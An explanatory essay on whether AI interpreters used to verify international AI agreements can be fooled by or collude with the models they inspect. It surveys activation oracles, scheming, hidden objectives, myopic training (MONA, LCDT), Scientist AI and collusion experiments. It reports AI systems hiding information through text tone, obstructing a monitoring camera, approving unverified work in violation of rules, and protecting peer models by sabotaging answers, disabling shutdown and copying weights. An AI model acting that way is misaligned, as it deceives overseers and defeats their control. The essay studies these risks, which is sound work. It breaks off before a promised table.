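# Can an AI interpreter without long-term goals be manipulated by, or collude with, the model it inspects?

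## Using one neural network to inspect another

An AI interpreter is an AI system that reads the internal numbers of another AI system and describes in words what they represent. Researchers mostly build interpreters to check their own models. Governments could also use them to check each other's models, which is harder. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the goals of their most capable AI systems. For example, neither will run a system that aims to sabotage the other's power grid or escape its own operators' control. The state that owns a system is the host state, and the state that wants to know the system's goals is the inspecting state. Even if the host state handed over every number in its model, the inspecting state would still not know the model's goals, because nobody can work them out from those numbers unaided. The inspecting state may therefore need another AI to interpret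 the numbers, and it would then have to worry about both the interpreter and the inspected model.

### Where an objective sits in a neural network

The neural networks behind current chatbots perform a long series of calculations, arranged in layers. A network's *weights* are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. At each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of a few thousand activations.

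In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the program should do, and a patient inspector can in principle find the line. The weights of the interpreter and of the model it inspects contain no such statement, because nobody writes them. Training adjusts them in small steps toward outputs that score well. If a network comes to pursue something, the pursuit results from very many weights acting together.

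Knowing how the host state scored a model's outputs isn't enough to determine the model's aims either. A model that aims to help its operators and a model that aims to look helpful until it has more freedom can give the same outputs in training and earn the same scores. The second pattern, behaving well under observation in order to pursue a different aim later, is called scheming. Because scheming is possible, observed good behaviour is weak evidence about a model's aims. The broader term *hidden objective* covers any aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model, or its builder, does not disclose.

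### What states could verify in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree*, 2026), but neither agreement limits the goals an AI system may pursue.

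The technical proposals are more detailed, and most of the detail concerns hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four checks:

- that a declared model really came out of the training run its owner describes;
- that declared models have the properties the rules require;
- that known data centres do no undeclared work;
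- that nobody is hiding a data centre.

Six layers of evidence could support these checks: security features inside chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage. A limit on objectives would fall under the check for required properties. Baker and colleagues discuss how a state could confidentially run agreed tests for such properties on a rival's model, but they leave aside the question of which tests would measure the right thing as a separate unsolved problem.

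In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They list deep inspection of activations and weights among the possible kinds of test, but exclude from their scope the methods needed to follow reasoning that a model does not write out. They also warn that full access to a model may not be enough, because a host state could train in a forbidden capability and make it accessible only with a password, expecting that no known test would reveal it.

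The other proposals have the same gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers ways to locate AI chips, rule out large training runs on known chips, and confirm that model evaluations are authentic. An authentic evaluation, meaning one in which the state tested the same model it deploys, can still miss one of the model's objectives. MIRI's *Summary* of the work describes the science of evaluations as being in its early stages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to gather raw evidence of what a computing cluster did, but expressly leaves open whether the declared work obeys the rules.

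Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into 34 categories, among them satellite surveillance, chip registries, kill-switches and rerunning declared workloads. No category covers reading what a model aims at. That count needs some care, because the two authors set out to survey agreements that rely on controlling hardware, and so the absence is partly a matter of what they chose to include. Still, with two of the most detailed reports declaring the matter out of scope, it seems fair to call the content of a model's objectives the least developed part of verification. (The hardware parts are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip and sensor layers until there is substantial further research.)

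Arms control has always relied on physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. They think the methods that try to reverse-engineer networks into parts a human can understand do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

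The host state, for its part, worries that inspectors could use their access to spy. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that it remains conjecture whether monitoring AI computing can prove compliance to a rival state without revealing secrets. The worry is greater with a tool that answers questions about a model's internals, especially if it will answer any question. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspector who tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern and learns from the result where the host state's army is vulnerable.

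### How an activation oracle works

One working interpreter is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried it on models that an earlier team had trained to play the game Taboo. Each of these models steers the user toward guessing a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using the word itself. The word was not in the training text and is not in the prompt. It exists only in the weights, which makes it a small, harmless stand-in for a hidden objective. An inspection goes like this:

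1. Run the inspected model on a prompt. Here the prompt demands the secret word, and the model gives a harmless reply that does not reveal it.
2. Copy out the activations from a layer about halfway through the network, one list of numbers for each token.
3. Write a prompt for the oracle. It has the layer number, a row of placeholder characters (one for each copied list), and a question in ordinary English: "What is the secret word in this text?"
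4. Insert the copied activations. While the oracle processes its prompt, the software adds each copied list to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer.
5. Read the oracle's answer.

The insertion in step 4 follows a short formula:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation copied from the inspected model, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, h′ is the result, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by ‖h‖ keeps its direction but makes it as long as h, so the oracle receives no information about the original activation's size.

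Each oracle can interpret these numbers because Karvonen and colleagues built it from the same base model as the network it reads, adding a comparatively small set of trained adjustments. They then trained it on about a million practice examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, and some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to guess the words just before or after the ones whose activations it was given. None of the practice activations came from a model that someone had retrained to keep a secret. Training takes little compute, about 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 chip-hours for one with 70 billion.

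Across the 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier interpretability method, which translates activations directly into vocabulary words, named it 4% of the time. On a different task, where the inspected model follows a coded instruction and conceals it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle needed a single question to get these results, while the older methods needed pipelines tuned by hand for each task.

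Another of the original tests is closer to what an inspecting state would care about. The team retrained six models on bad advice about money, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the *difference* between each model's activations before and after retraining, and an auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what had changed. The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, the score for naming the subject of the retraining without noticing that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally outside the subject of the bad advice, so a higher score may not have been possible. Still, knowing only that a model has had extra training in finance would be of little use to a treaty inspector.

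Later work asks more specific questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to have a known flaw (a *model organism*) and asks the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The experimenters ask this with the two options in both orders, since an oracle may favour whichever it read last, and compare how strongly it leans toward each.

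Measuring an oracle's internal preference between answers matters because its words alone can mislead. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer is a plain sentence that doesn't indicate how certain it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. When the task was to spot flattery of the user, the original oracle's stated answers were right half the time, no better than chance. Yet its internal preference for "Yes" over "No" ranked a true case above a false one about 83% of the time. An inspector who read only the answers would have collected reassuring denials that were nearly worthless as evidence.

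Bauer and colleagues improved the training but still report frequent invented answers. Their best remedy is to ask repeatedly. On Taboo, with a different set-up from the original, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Repetition filters out guesses, but it would not remove a false answer that the interpreter gives every time, which is the kind of answer that would help a host state conceal something.

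### Collusion, manipulation and shared error

An interpreter might report that the inspected model has no aim of copying itself out of the host state's data centres when the model does have that aim. This false report could have at least three quite different explanations.

- *Collusion.* The interpreter denies the aim because it has an aim of its own, which the inspected model, once free, could advance.
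- *Manipulation.* The interpreter denies the aim because the host state trained the inspected model so that its activations, on any prompt an inspector is likely to use, resemble those of a model without the aim. The interpreter gains nothing by the denial.
- *Shared error.* The interpreter denies the aim because both systems grew from one base model that never learned to tell escape from routine backup, and so the interpreter is blind at the very spot where the inspected model hides something.

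Collusion differs from manipulation in that the misreport serves one of the interpreter's own goals. The benefit to a colluding interpreter could come from the inspected model or from that model's builder. In manipulation, the inspected model itself could craft the signal that fools the interpreter. Shared error requires no motive or crafted signal, only a common origin or a common gap in training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so this worry is not purely theoretical. Ordinary mistakes, like most of the wrong guesses at Taboo, are a fourth category, and more testing should at least show how common they are.

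The inspecting state sees the same denial in every case, but the remedies differ. Changing the interpreter's goals could prevent collusion without making doctored activations any less misleading. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for a similar task. He suggests that AI reviewers could screen a laboratory's code for forbidden research, and adds that someone would have to ensure that outsiders cannot trick the reviewers, that the reviewers are not trying to sabotage verification, and that they are good at the job.

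Sabotage is a particular concern for activation oracles. An oracle starts as a copy of a general-purpose model, often the same one the inspected model came from, and a few hours of extra training give little reason to think that any aims in the original are gone. Natural language autoencoders, a newer design in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text, also start from language models. Anyone who cannot read the inspected model's objectives cannot read the interpreter's either, and adding a second interpreter to check the first would raise the same problem.

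One proposal tries to stop this regress by removing the interpreter's reasons to lie. The interpreter would be built to care only about its present answer, to have no goals about the world at all, or to do only a single job. The inspected model could then offer it nothing in exchange for lying, because a system with no stake in the future has no use for a promise of future help. The proposal rests on the idea that an interpreter with fewer goals needs less trust, so two states that would never accept each other's general-purpose AI as an honest witness might accept one of these, whoever builds and runs it. This is an appealing answer to collusion, but manipulation and shared error work just as well on an interpreter without goals, so if the restrictions help against those problems, it must be for some other reason.

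## Short-sighted, goalless and single-task are three different restrictions

The three proposed restrictions have the following definitions.

- A *short-sighted* (or *myopic*) interpreter chooses each output only for its immediate result and gives no weight to later ones.
- A *goalless* (or *non-agentic*) interpreter produces descriptions or predictions without choosing them for their effects on the world.
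- A *single-task* interpreter does one kind of job, such as answering a fixed set of questions about activations. Its builders made it for that job and its operators permit no other.

None of these properties implies another. A chess program does a single job, but it plans many moves ahead and has a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "goal" to mean a preference for one outcome over another, and the program prefers winning. A general assistant that writes each reply only to please the current user is short-sighted, but it has a goal and will take on any task. A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue any kind of document, so even if it is goalless, it isn't single-task.

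Goallessness is harder to separate from short-sightedness, since a system that ignores all its effects on the world also ignores the later ones. But a pure predictor can still give weight to its own later accuracy without preferring any state of the world. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) explains that training scores a language model on a whole passage, so the model gives up a little accuracy on the next word when that helps it predict later words. For example, when it processes "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

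### Four interpreters compared

A *linear probe* is the simplest interpreter in use. It multiplies each activation in a list by a fitted number, adds up the products and outputs a score for one question, such as whether a statement is false. It can't look ahead. A classifier fitted in the ordinary way also has no goal by the criterion of Bengio and colleagues, though one fitted with one class artificially counted double does have a preference. An inspecting state might want that preference, since it would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a hidden objective. The preference is harmless in a probe because it can only shift the scores.

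An activation oracle is a less clear case. The questions it was trained on had fixed answers, so that training never rewarded it for what happened after it answered. But Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from finished chat models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, argues that training a model to please makes it "care", in effect, about the consequences of its outputs. By that argument, only the last few hours of an oracle's training are goalless.

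A chat model that writes a single report about another model has the same history and fewer limits. Writing a report takes hundreds of steps, so an early paragraph can set up a later one. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of future reasoning in language models' internal states and found that the models mostly move from one step to the next, with a short planning horizon. This is mildly reassuring, but the paper measured how far ahead the models compute, not the time horizon of their goals.

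The fourth case is an auditing agent that chooses its own tools and remembers what it has found. *AuditBench* (2026) describes one such agent, which uses a configurable set of tools to examine 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Its assignment is narrow, but it has to pursue a finding over many steps, each useful mainly for what it makes possible later.

| Interpreter | Short-sighted? | Goalless? | Single-task? |
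|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation oracle | In its last training stage; its reasoning is unknown | In its last training stage only | Partly: one kind of input, but any question |
| Chat model writing one report | Not within the report; unknown beyond it | Probably not | No |
| Auditing agent with tools and memory | No | No | In its assignment only |

Only the probe clearly has all three properties, and it can answer only the one question its builders fitted it for.

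### Short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted reasoning

The usual formal definition of short-sightedness uses a discount factor. Suppose an agent receives reward r₀ now, r₁ at the next step, and so on. It values its prospects at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. A short-sighted agent has γ = 0, which removes every term but the first.

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger separate two things this definition could describe. *Myopic training* scores each output only on its immediate result, while *myopic cognition* is a property of the reasoning inside the finished model. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, because training scores only outputs, and an interpreter with long-term aims could earn the same scores as one that cares only about the present answer. Xu and Hubinger also say that nobody has yet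 defined myopic cognition precisely.

Xu and Hubinger illustrate the difference with a button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point in the current round and costs it 10 points in the next. An agent that wants points and is short-sighted always presses. An agent that holds back is giving up something now for more later, as a scheming model does. Refusal therefore looks like a useful warning sign. The trouble is that an agent could also have the immediate goal of not pressing the button, and it would be perfectly short-sighted and never press. In fact some short-sighted goal fits any sequence of actions whatever. An interpreter whose immediate goal is to write "no hidden objective" satisfies the definition too, so an inspecting state would need to know what the interpreter is short-sighted *about*. (Certain bargains might also tempt an agent with γ = 0 to act for the future, which is a separate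 problem.)

Short-sighted values also don't require short-sighted thinking. Predicting the next move in a chess game means working out how the opponent will respond several moves later. Similarly, an interpreter that reports a model's plan to wait two years before acting has to represent those two years, even if it doesn't care about them.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an informal attempt at the AI company Conjecture to build short-sightedness into the network itself. The experimenters trained four ordinary language models and four in which they blocked the training signal that shapes earlier computation to serve later predictions. The loss in performance was minimal at 117 million weights but grew with size, up to the largest models at 1.5 billion. The essay gives no figures for the loss and warns against relying on the result. If the trend holds, the loss would be greatest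 for the large interpreters that states would most want. Blocking the signal also affects only what training optimises directly, and the essay identifies no clear way to verify that a model's internal reasoning is short-sighted.

### MONA trains for short-sightedness

The most developed training method of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action for all the reward that follows it, so a model can learn an early move whose only purpose is to make a later cheat possible. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", strengthens each action only for

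immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgment, made before anything happens, of how useful the action will be later. The foresight thus comes from the overseer, and the model has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good.

The experiment most relevant to inspection used loan applications. A language model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The experimenters set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

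Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet almost never incurred a penalty. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. Given the same income and expenses, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's with suspicion. When the experimenters swapped only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as was possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

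The other two experiments had the same pattern. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs could pass. The MONA model earned a lower measured score but wrote programs that did better on tests it had never seen. In the other, a simple simulated agent had to push a block into a hole while monitored by a camera. With a long planning horizon, it learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could score twice, but it didn't learn to do this with a horizon of one step.

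So short-sighted training can remove even a multi-step cheat that nobody has detected, but it has limits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though the same theorem leaves it an incentive to control its present approval. An interpreter trained this way gains nothing by setting up a deception for next month, but it still gains from a report that the inspector likes today, whether or not the report is true. MONA doesn't address single-step cheats, and a report is a single step. It also doesn't remove aims that the model acquired elsewhere, for instance when developers tried to give it a character.

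The approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. In a variant of the loan experiment, the team based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the text, and the cheating returned. An inspecting state that used MONA would therefore have to reward reports for seeming sound to a careful reader beforehand. It could not reward them for how the resulting decision turned out, even though a government would naturally want to use that kind of feedback.

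### LCDT makes an interpreter indifferent to the truth

MONA leaves the interpreter with a motive to influence the inspector. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a decision rule that would remove it. An agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory maps what causes what, predicts the result of each available action, and picks the action with the best expected result. "Lonely" causal decision theory, or LCDT, adds one step. Before choosing, the agent cuts the last link in every path on its map that leads from its own choice to the choice of another agent, including its future self. It then reasons as if nothing it does could affect their decisions.

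This short-sightedness is about agents, not time. An LCDT agent could still start a factory because of what the factory will produce in ten years, provided that no one else's decision lies on the causal path from its action to that output. It can't plan to deceive someone, because it assumes that a deceived person decides exactly as an undeceived one would.

The rule has an awkward result for an interpreter. Suppose the interpreter has found a hidden objective and can report it or deny it. Its reward is 1 if a human inspector approves the report and 0 otherwise. The inspector can partly check reports, and approves a true one with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.2. An ordinary causal reasoner tells the truth, because that gives it the higher expected reward.

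The LCDT interpreter first cuts the link from its report to the inspector's decision. It has to put something in place of that decision, so it uses a fixed guess about its own behaviour. If it guesses that it is equally likely to report truly or falsely, the chance of approval is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

and this chance is the same whichever report it now writes. A true report is worth 0.55 and a false report is worth 0.55. A different guess would change the number but not the tie. The essay acknowledges the problem for human approval in general, and remarks that such an agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door. In a related case, where an LCDT agent is indifferent about rewriting its own code, the essay assumes that the agent will do whatever is cheapest. For an interpreter, the cheapest report may well be "nothing found".

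The difficulty is that the inspector's reaction to the report makes both manipulation and honesty worthwhile. A reward design can avoid tying these incentives together if no agent's choice determines how the report is rewarded. There are at least three ways to arrange this.

1. Software compares the report with a known answer. This works on model organisms, where the experimenters implanted the objective themselves.
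2. A human expert writes down an answer before seeing the report, and the interpreter earns its reward by matching it. The report has no effect on what the expert wrote, so there is no link to cut.
3. A measuring device or program scores the report without any answer key. A commenter on the essay points out that LCDT should perform well here, so long as the agent doesn't class the device or program as an agent.

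The first two designs require someone who already knows the answer, so they could be used for training but not for an actual inspection. The third is closer to how a natural language autoencoder is scored, but that score depends on a second language model. If the interpreter's map labels that model as an agent, the link disappears and the tie returns.

Labelling can also fail in the other direction. If the map represents the inspector as a collection of mechanical parts, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT cuts no links and permits deception. The essay leaves open how an AI would learn the right labels, and offers only suggestions for building LCDT into a trained network. LCDT is best understood as a precise example of what short-sighted reasoning could mean.

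### The case for a goalless predictor

A goalless interpreter would avoid the tie differently, because it wouldn't choose reports for their rewards. There are two main arguments that such a system is possible.

The older one, known as the *simulators* view, holds that a language model trained only to predict text resembles a set of physical laws more than a creature living under them. Such a model will write a villain's scheme as readily as the villain's defeat, and the ambition belongs to the character, not the model. The training process gives this view some support. The training text exists before the model predicts anything, so the model can't change that text and never earns a better score by making the world easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property *consequence-blindness*. The essay adds that the property holds only partly once the training text includes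 the output of language models, as much of the text on the internet now does.

The second argument concerns a proposed design called Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. *The Scientist AI*, a later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes all three as matters of degree. The aim is to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two. One part of the design proposes causal theories to explain a body of data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

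A language model learns what people write, whereas a Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a sentence and treat the truth of the sentence as an unobserved fact with its own probability. This would be very useful in an inspection. If the inspected model writes that it has no wish to escape, the Scientist AI would record only that the model wrote this. It would estimate separately, from all the evidence, how likely the statement is to be true.

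In principle, each question has one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system can't choose between answers based on their effects. Bengio and colleagues note an exception for questions that assume something impossible, where the probability is undefined and any answer fits. They also argue that hidden agendas are unlikely to survive in the theories, because longer theories start with lower probability. A theory with ten extra bits of instructions starts out 1,024 times less likely.

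Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the training rule stricter. Nothing that happens after a prediction goes into use may influence the training of the predictor that made it, and developers may not even choose between saved versions on that basis. From this they derive a limit on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

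P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Training moves through predictors with different amounts of error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem is sound given its assumptions, but the case that R and C are small in practice rests on argument, not measurement. The paper also lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

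### A predictor can still imitate an agent

The main objection is that a system with no goals of its own can represent goals and act them out. Bengio and colleagues concede the simplest version in their 2025 paper. A user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent with some goal would do next and carry out each answer, and the combination would be an agent even if the predictor alone is not. An activation oracle in a loop that picks each question based on the last answer would likewise be an auditing agent.

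An interpreter could also imitate the inspected model within a single answer. It has to represent a scheming model's plan to describe it. Activation oracles are also trained to predict the next words, so if the inspected model is about to deny having an aim, the oracle's best guess is that denial. A badly worded question might produce the schemer's own statement instead of a description of the schemer. Scientist AI's answer to this is to separate claims from facts, but the standard oracle has no such separation built in.

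A deeper worry is that learning to predict agents well might create something agent-like inside the predictor that gives coherent explanations but distorts the few answers that matter. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor would need a coordinated pattern of errors, that such patterns are rare, and that training doesn't favor them, though they don't claim to have ruled the possibility out. Their argument is reasonable for harms that require many false answers or very large errors, but weaker for treaty inspection, where one false "no" about one model might be enough to cause harm.

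### What a single-task interpreter may be limited in

Limiting an interpreter to a single task is the easiest of the three restrictions to write into a treaty, but it is also the vaguest, because it can apply to the interpreter's training, inputs, outputs or memory. It also doesn't stop the interpreter from having goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025) think narrow agents could be safe enough if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that narrow systems could still collude.

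Limiting the training data restricts an interpreter less than one might expect. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained only on the narrower material from earlier work could already do some tasks very unlike their training questions, including finding secrets. The oracles keep the base model's general abilities even after a narrow final stage of training. A linear probe is more restricted because it has no other abilities.

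An input limit might allow the interpreter to receive activations but no documents, no internet access and none of the inspected model's conversations. Bauer and colleagues point out that an oracle can still reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. This makes it hard to tell whether a correct answer came from reading the model's internals, and words the host state thought it had withheld may reach the interpreter anyway. A fixed list of questions is a more dependable input limit, and it would stop an inspector from asking about camouflage patterns.

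Output limits are the easiest to enforce. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, while a page of free text can carry thousands, some of which could encode a message that no inspector notices. A Scientist AI would return only probabilities, which fall in between. However, an interpreter that can only answer yes or no can't name an objective that isn't on its list.

A memory limit makes every question a fresh start, so the same question always gets the same answer. Bengio and colleagues want this for Scientist AI because an agent needs some lasting record of its goal to pursue it. But a system without memory can still be far-sighted, because a goal fixed in its weights is present at every fresh start and may concern the distant future. Operators can also accidentally undo the limit by pasting earlier answers into later questions. Even if they don't, a hidden agent might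 work out its situation from clues in the question, so Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving out any reference to the AI itself. That advice is hard to apply to activation oracles, because each one reads the activations of a model built from the same base as itself.

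## The argument that such an interpreter cannot collude

The hope behind all three restrictions is that they leave the interpreter with no reason to lie for the inspected model. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. To collude is to give up a correct report now for some later benefit.
2. The interpreter values nothing beyond its present report, or values nothing at all.
3. So nothing the inspected model could offer would move the interpreter.
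4. So the interpreter does not collude.

The argument works best against a bribe. Suppose the inspected model plans to escape and could later do the interpreter a favour. Bengio and colleagues explain collusion in these terms in their 2025 paper: if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by working together at humans' expense, then doing so is rational, and nobody has to program it. An interpreter with no goals, or with goals that end at its current answer, has no use for the favour. (An interpreter that is merely single-task gets no such protection, because it can still have long-term goals.)

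### Misreporting can pay immediately

Premise 1 assumes that the benefit of colluding always comes later. A game designed by Shi and colleagues is a counterexample. In each of ten episodes, two AI agents each solve a task and then check the other's work, and they remember the earlier episodes. An agent may approve the other's work only after reading the complete log of how the other did it. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so an agent that follows this rule has to reject every time. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict matches the truth about the other's work.

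Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, worked out the incentives. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, the average payoffs are

approve without the log: 10p
reject: 10(1 − p)

In their runs p was about 0.87, so approving was worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. An agent with no interest in later episodes would still do best to approve work it hadn't checked.

The agents took a while to discover this, and none broke the rule in the first episode. But agents that followed the rule kept getting feedback from the game that their verdicts were wrong, and they began to reinterpret the rule in their private notes. By the sixth episode, every agent without special training had approved unverified work.

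An inspecting state could recreate this problem by accident. Suppose that few of the models it inspects have a hidden objective, and that it rewards the interpreter whenever a report turns out to be right. When the interpreter can't make sense of a particular model, its best policy is to clear the model anyway. The state could add a penalty for clearing a bad model, but the penalty might have to be enormous. Luo and colleagues consider a scheme that gives 1 point for a right verdict, takes 1 point for a wrong one, and takes a further λ points for approving bad work. Unverified approval stops paying only when

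λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the extra penalty has to exceed about 11 points. It would have to exceed 196 points if 99% of inspected models were clean, and nearly 2,000 if 99.9% were.

Luo and colleagues got much better results by basing rewards on the evidence behind a verdict. In their scheme, an agent loses a point for approving without the log, even if the work was good, and loses nothing for rejecting without it. After this training, the share of episodes in which both agents approved unverified work fell from 65% to 1%. The scheme requires a program that can check whether the evidence arrived, and Luo and colleagues say it doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. Software could confirm that an interpreter received a model's activations, but deciding whether they support the interpreter's report takes judgment, so the scheme would only partly carry over to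 inspection.

One could repair premise 1 by defining collusion as misreporting for the sake of *some* benefit, now or later. Premise 2 then has to be stronger too. The interpreter must care only about whether its present report is correct, and not about the points or approval the report earns. Caring only about the present report is no longer enough.

### An interpreter might protect a model without being offered anything

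Step 3 concerns what the inspected model could offer, but an interpreter might protect it without being offered anything. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes tests of eight leading models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All eight acted to protect another model, although the experimenters only told them about past interactions with it and never asked them to protect it. The models deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, and tried to copy model weights to outside servers. Rates of these behaviours reached 99% in some cases. The models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, which is hard to explain as a trade.

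According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suspect that the models learned from human data to protect others, or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents. If that aversion extends to the act of writing an incriminating report, even a perfectly short-sighted interpreter could have it. An interpreter with no goals could not, but activation oracles start out as chat models roughly like those in the experiments. The experiments are therefore a reason to doubt premise 2 for activation oracles. They don't show that an oracle would lie, because they tested general assistants that knew about a peer, not interpreters reading activations.

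Misreporting can also outlast its reward. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents play a version of the checking game until they had twice approved each other's unverified work. He then saved each pair's memory and restarted the pair under different conditions. When he told the agents that rewards had ended, they still approved each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes on the three models tested. When he erased both agents' memories instead, the behaviour stopped in every case.

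Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. With rewards off, the new agent never approved unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. Cahyono thinks it had learned, against the rule, to accept a summary as sufficient evidence. The remaining agent was not approving work in exchange for anything, so its behavior was more like a bad habit, which an interpreter could develop even if it valued nothing.

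### Collusive results can come from systems with no intent to collude

Economists have studied a more extreme case, in which simple pricing programs reach the result of collusion without any plan to do so. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed independent, short-sighted learning programs. Each program keeps an estimate of what every action earns, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. With two sellers, the cycle goes roughly like this:

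1. Both programs charge a high price, and each records that high prices pay well.
2. One program tries a low price at random, takes the other's customers, and records that low prices pay even better.
3. It keeps its price low, the other program soon does the same, and both now earn little. Their estimates for low prices fall.
4. Neither program has tried a high price lately, so its estimate for high prices still dates from step 1. That estimate is now the higher one, and both go back to charging high prices.

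The cycle involves no promises, threats or messages, and it disappears if the programs update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different learning rule. Its model leaves no means of open or tacit collusion, yet prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels and then fall back.

These programs learn from each other's behaviour as they go. An inspecting state could prevent that by freezing the interpreter's weights and erasing its memory after each report. But the examples show that two systems with no motive to collude can still end up acting as if they had an agreement.

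The conclusion in step 4 is also narrower than a state would want, because it rules out only collusion, even if both repaired premises are true. The argument is only about the interpreter's goals, so it does not rule out manipulation or shared error, which are failures in what the interpreter can detect.

A state also could not easily work out afterwards which problem it had. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems. Shared training data or similar designs can make independent systems appear to coordinate, and there is no record of a secret agreement to settle the question.

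### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued more broadly that collusion between AI systems is fragile. His argument doesn't need premise 2, because he assumes that the systems might well try to deceive people together and looks for arrangements in which they would fail. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the six conditions that favour collusion and the six that hinder it. The last column of the table below applies them to one interpreter that reads one model.

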